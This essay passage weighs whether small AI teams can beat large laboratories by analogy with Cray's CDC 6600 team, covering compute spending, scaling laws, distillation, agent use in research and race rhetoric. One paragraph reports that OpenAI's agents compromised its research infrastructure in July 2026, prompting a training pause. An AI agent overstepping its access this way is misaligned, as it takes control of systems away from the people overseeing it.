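4. Small AI teams will therefore beat large ones, or large laboratories should at least fear them.

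If any step before the conclusion is false, the 6600 is no reason to expect small AI teams to win, although they might win for other reasons.

### Whom the 34 people beat

Cray's laboratory designed a faster computer than IBM could deliver before late 1967, but IBM had not sent thousands of engineers to compete with it. After Stretch, IBM moved its best designers to System/360 and chose to develop its next supercomputer slowly. In 1962 it was planning to deliver that machine in 1967.

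The largest AI laboratories have made the opposite choice. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from their most capable models and have no equivalent of System/360 to protect. Google is more like IBM, because most of its income comes from advertising, and it held back its early chatbot. But within five months of ChatGPT's release it had merged its two laboratories and given them one main product, while IBM took almost two years after Control Data's announcement to set up ACS.

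### Size and focus

The later machines are better evidence that focus caused success than that small size did. Several small teams failed, including two of Cray's own, and the STAR-100 suffered because too many people could add requirements. The 6600 also depended on Fairchild's new silicon transistor.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that a group with one goal beats a larger organisation that is busy with something else. This gives small AI laboratories little advantage, since the large ones now have the same goal.

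### Compute as a product and as an input

The third step, that the two kinds of laboratory face the same problem, is the weakest. Cray's product was a fast computer, and he could not buy one because nothing that fast existed until his laboratory designed it. IBM found with ACS that money could not replace a good design. An AI laboratory sells a model, and fast computers are among the things it needs to make one. It can buy or rent as many chips as it can pay for and manufacturers can supply.

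*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes about 500 machines that came into use between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but include many of the largest known machines.

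The most powerful known AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. xAI was only about two years old but had enough money to buy the machine, whereas in 1963 nobody could have had the most powerful computer without designing it.

However, owning the machine did not determine who had the best model. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), judged that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Some large companies also design some of their own chips. Reed points to those that Google, Amazon and Microsoft designed to suit a few kinds of AI program. Their engineers face something like Cray's problem, although a chip that falls short need not ruin the company, because it can still buy from Nvidia.

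### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data it learned from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known versions in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. 1.69 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so ten times the compute is enough to train a model with about 3.2 times as many adjustable values on 3.2 times as much data.

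The table starts from a model of the size Hoffmann's team trained. The last column expresses the error as a number of choices, so 6.9 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 6.9 equally likely tokens.

| Training operations | Adjustable values | Tokens | Error above the 1.69 floor | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 6.9 |
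| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 6.5 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 6.1 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by about 29 per cent. The improvement is expensive, but a laboratory can predict it before spending the money. Supercomputer designers had no such formula, and IBM's target for Stretch was a round number.

This predictability favours rich laboratories. It also shows how a small team could compete, because a method that reaches the same error with a tenth of the operations is as useful as having ten times the chips. But the formula predicts only how well a model guesses text. It does not predict whether customers will want the model, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4.5, and it does not cover the later training that teaches models to reason.

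### Spending per person

Nobody seems to have published a development budget for the 6600, so the figure for Cray's laboratory below is an estimate. It assumes that each of the 34 people cost $20,000 a year in 1963, including overheads. This is probably high, because IBM's planned engineering budget for Stretch was $15 million for about 300 staff, or $50,000 each over several years. Prices have risen about elevenfold since 1963.

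DeepSeek's lower figure is a year's rent for the 2,048 chips that trained V3, at the $2 per chip per hour the company used in its own accounts. The higher figure adds the company's 10,000 older chips at an assumed $1 per chip per hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, and the table shows twice that amount to cover a year.

| Laboratory | Spending in a year | Staff | Spending per person |
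|---|---|---|---|
| Cray's laboratory, 1963, in 2026 dollars | $7.5 million, mostly on people | 34 | $220,000 |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | $36 million to $123 million on chips alone | 150 in research and engineering | $240,000 to $820,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.4 billion on research, including pay | 4,500 employees of all kinds | $3 million |

The OpenAI figure understates spending per researcher, because it divides the money among everyone the company employed in March 2026, including sales staff. If the average employee cost $1 million a year, almost $2 million each would still be left, mostly for compute. Even DeepSeek, known for its thrift, spent at least as much on chips per researcher as Cray's laboratory probably spent per person in total.

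In 1963 a company that wanted to copy Cray's laboratory needed the right 34 people and a few hundred thousand dollars a year. An AI start-up with the right 34 people and OpenAI's spending per person would need about $100 million a year and would still have less than a hundredth of OpenAI's compute. It could run perhaps one or two medium-sized experiments in the time OpenAI took to run dozens.

### How a laboratory with a tenth of the compute keeps up

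In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI considered whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute can still compete. Such a laboratory could invent better methods than the leaders, copy theirs, or train on the output of their models, but only the first could take it into the lead.

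A shortage of compute encourages invention but makes new ideas harder to test. DeepSeek found ways to save memory and to train reasoning models cheaply, and a laboratory with little compute risks less money on an unusual design than a company whose training runs are many times larger. Researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at a larger scale, however, and laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer, help more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI therefore thinks that laboratories with little compute are, if anything, less likely to find the next important method.

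Richer laboratories can also hire the people who have the ideas. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Cray's laboratory kept a small group of excellent engineers together in Wisconsin, and IBM was not offering them several times their salaries to leave.

Copying is quicker than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories had their own within months. But the leaders can copy too, especially from laboratories that publish their models. Copying still takes time, because the follower must find out which of the leader's methods matter and then train a model for perhaps three months while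 the leader moves on.

Epoch AI thinks distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, helps more than copying and might cut the compute a follower needs several-fold. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a mathematics test. An Alibaba model with slightly fewer active parameters scored 94.3 per cent after training on R1's answers, but one with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 83.9 per cent. On a harder competition test the smallest model scored 28.9 per cent, against R1's 79.8, so distillation cannot fully transfer a large model's skill to a very small one.

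These estimates explain why followers trail by months instead of years. If the leaders' machines become 2.5 times as powerful every year, a laboratory with a tenth of their compute has as much as they had about two and a half years earlier. If distillation and copying together cut its compute needs four times as much as the leaders' own methods cut theirs, the remaining gap is a factor of 2.5, or one year. Open-weight models were three to ten months behind in 2026, depending on the test. The calculation is rough because it assumes that total spending and the power of the largest machines grow together, but it suggests that the followers' savings are real but not enough to put them in the lead.

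Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most and that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap in compute, but says its evidence is limited and a breakthrough could prove it wrong. The 6600 was such a breakthrough in supercomputing. But Control Data's rivals could not respond by buying ten times as many transistors, whereas a large AI laboratory could adopt a small rival's discovery and run it on a much larger machine.

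Google's recent experience also suggests that compute matters most. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and more investment in the organisation, as Decrypt reported in October. "Investment in the organisation" is vague and could include the kind of focus that Piore admired in Cray's laboratory. But Google, which has plenty of both people and chips, did not attribute the score to having fewer people.

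### Choosing the right experiment

If compute decides the contest, a researcher who learns as much from half as many experiments is very valuable. This skill, known as research taste, is the best argument for small teams in AI because it depends on who the researchers are, not how many there are.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared human experts with AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The expert or model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. The score measured how efficiently each used compute. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model is more efficient even at the low end. The best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025.

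Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and choosing a direction for a year-long project is a different kind of decision. But Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, so it might have done better with an equal budget.

A gain of 2.3 times would reduce a tenfold shortage of compute to about fourfold, but only if the richer laboratory did not have the same model. Anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5, and Anthropic can use its next model internally before anyone else. Cray's judgement gave Control Data an advantage partly because IBM could not buy it. Once a laboratory can buy research taste as it buys chips, the small team loses the one advantage that money could not match.

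### What headcount means when agents do the work

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had written a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November, described a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. Watson measured Cray's laboratory by the number of people in it, and the same measure would put this team's size at one.

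These projects suited agents unusually well because a proof checker accepts or rejects each piece of work, and mathematicians had already worked out how the pieces fitted together. The agents therefore needed much less of the discussion that slows large human teams. AI laboratories have no such checker for judging whether a new training method is a good idea.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed published figures on agents in AI research. In mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them make about 25 hours, or one agent working around the clock for each researcher. This does not mean each researcher achieved as much as four people. Tunguz suggests that the apparent gain may be "just an AI working 24 hours a day" beside a human who works eight.

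Spending on agents grew even faster:

| Date in 2026 | Median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, at list prices |
|---|---|
| Late March | $14 a day |
| Mid-August | more than $600 a day |
| November report | $2,400 a day |

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI produced more than 50 times as much text and code through the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. Most of the team that wrote the paper work for OpenAI, which sells the tools. The amount of output also does not show how useful it was.

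The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) are more useful evidence. In October agents finished, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

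At $2,400 a day and 250 working days a year, each researcher uses $600,000 of AI a year. A new laboratory with 34 researchers working the same way would pay about $20 million a year for agents, almost three times the estimated cost of Cray's laboratory in today's money. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models, while an outside laboratory would pay list prices, perhaps to the company it wanted to overtake. Control Data also bought card readers from its competitor IBM, but card readers could not do design work, whereas agents would do some of the new laboratory's research.

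AI agents therefore make a laboratory of 34 people more plausible than it was in 2020, but only if it has a lot of money. They help large laboratories at least as much. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same.

It is unclear whether this is happening yet. Google reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research and development as a whole, although agents had automated some parts. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design and train their successors, a major factor in its growing abilities. The October report is better evidence,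 because it was a formal risk assessment and claimed less than a company might like to. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking several weeks later, and the two statements may refer to different stages of the work.

### How leaders react when rivals overtake them

Thomas Watson set up ACS to win back IBM's prestige. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has shown similar urgency in memos to staff. In one, quoted by Turing Post, he wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and recommended 60-hour weeks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In another memo, he demanded that Google "urgently bridge the gap" in models that work as agents.

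The reasons are partly different. Watson expected prestige to help sell ordinary computers, but the effect was weak. Brin described the goal as AI that can improve itself. If that happens, a small lead might grow, because the best model would also be the best at building the next one. According to The Next Web, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's strategy chief, calls self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI and concedes that current revenue cannot support the spending. Watson's case for ACS was similar, but he could point to what IBM had already gained from Stretch.

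Google reacted by reorganising, as IBM had. In August 2026 it made Demis Hassabis chair of DeepMind and put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the laboratory, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something isn't working, Google usually does "a huge reorg" and moves compute around.

Outsiders treated Google's position as a lasting weakness, much as people treat Watson's memo as proof about IBM. In a July note to investors, SemiAnalysis forecast that things would "only get worse" for Gemini because Google lacked the necessary conviction about self-improvement. In August, Albergotti's *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* (2026) put Google six months behind on coding. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) showed Google's new model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53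 points, 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. FutureSearch (2026) found that the model became generally available five months before the early end of the range FutureSearch had forecast. The model ranked ninth when it came out, so Google had returned to the leading group without taking first place.

Google almost certainly began training Argon before the August reorganisation, so the change of leadership deserves little of the credit. A single moment in a race is a poor basis for judging an organisation. A Watson-style memo written about Google in August would have needed revising by October.

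Albergotti argued that Google does not need the best model, since customers care whether AI does a task and what it costs. IBM's experience supports this, because it kept almost three-quarters of the computer market while Control Data had the fastest machine. Google also earns money when a rival wins. Pesce's *And Then There Were Two* describes how Google sells compute to Anthropic and compares Google to a landlord.

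### Early announcements and caution

IBM announced the Model 92 more than three years before a customer received any machine in the series. AI laboratories have much less to gain from announcing products so early. When Artificial Analysis published Argon's scores, Google was still rolling the model out to selected users, and made it generally available 13 days later. A laboratory buying a computer in 1964 expected to keep it for several years, so the promise of a better one could persuade it to wait. Someone who wants a better AI model can use a competitor's until the new one arrives and then switch, so they have no need to wait.

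IBM and Google both acted hastily after a competitor overtook them. IBM announced the Model 90s without the support of its own product testers, which led to a lawsuit against the company and gave customers inaccurate delivery dates. Google had let the public try only narrow demonstrations of its chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, and then it rushed out Bard. Haste at an AI laboratory could also harm people who never chose to use its products, for example if it released a model that can break into computer systems.

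Competition has not prevented every pause. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the system it used for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. But when OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra models on 7 August, researchers shifted most of the freed computing time to other models. The computing time for training and experiments with Astra fell by 59 per cent in a week, while the time for other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall.

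A safety limit on one model can shift work to another without slowing the laboratory much. That may be sensible if the other models are less dangerous, but such a limit is a poor way to slow progress overall. OpenAI asks what laboratories should do with the compute that new limits free up, and admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a statement, supported by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, warning that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. IBM left the supercomputer market in 1961 without much harm to its business because it had other products. An AI laboratory that did the same would lose its main product, so companies would need an agreement to slow down without such harm.

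### Is it a race?

Some researchers think the word "race" is part of the problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, criticise the idea that the United States must beat China to artificial general intelligence. They argue that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. They also argue that a race could make war more likely, by speeding up military automation and making each side afraid that the other is about to get ahead, and that nobody would win if the winner lost control of its AI. They cite earlier critics, including Katja Grace, who wrote "AI is not an arms race" for Time in 2023.

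They also argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. This is the most important factual claim in the dispute, because if China is not racing, a country that races against it creates the danger it fears. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that China's latest Five-Year Plan was moving the country towards a stronger push for AGI. Chinese companies are competing for customers and rankings, but this does not show that their government is trying to build superintelligence first.

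Supporters of racing can answer that the United States cannot safely wait for proof. If a lead in AI could become permanent, being a year late might matter far more than it did for IBM. Critics reply that the same possibility makes careless haste more dangerous. Both sides assume that progress could suddenly accelerate, but evidence from Google and OpenAI suggests that agents are helping researchers without yet replacing them.

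The supercomputer contest was easier to judge than the AI race is. Livermore could run its own programs on a 6600 and see how much faster they finished. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and measure than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who was ahead. Stretch's reputation collapsed within weeks once customers had timed it, but a government that overestimates a rival's secret AI can't test it to correct the mistake.
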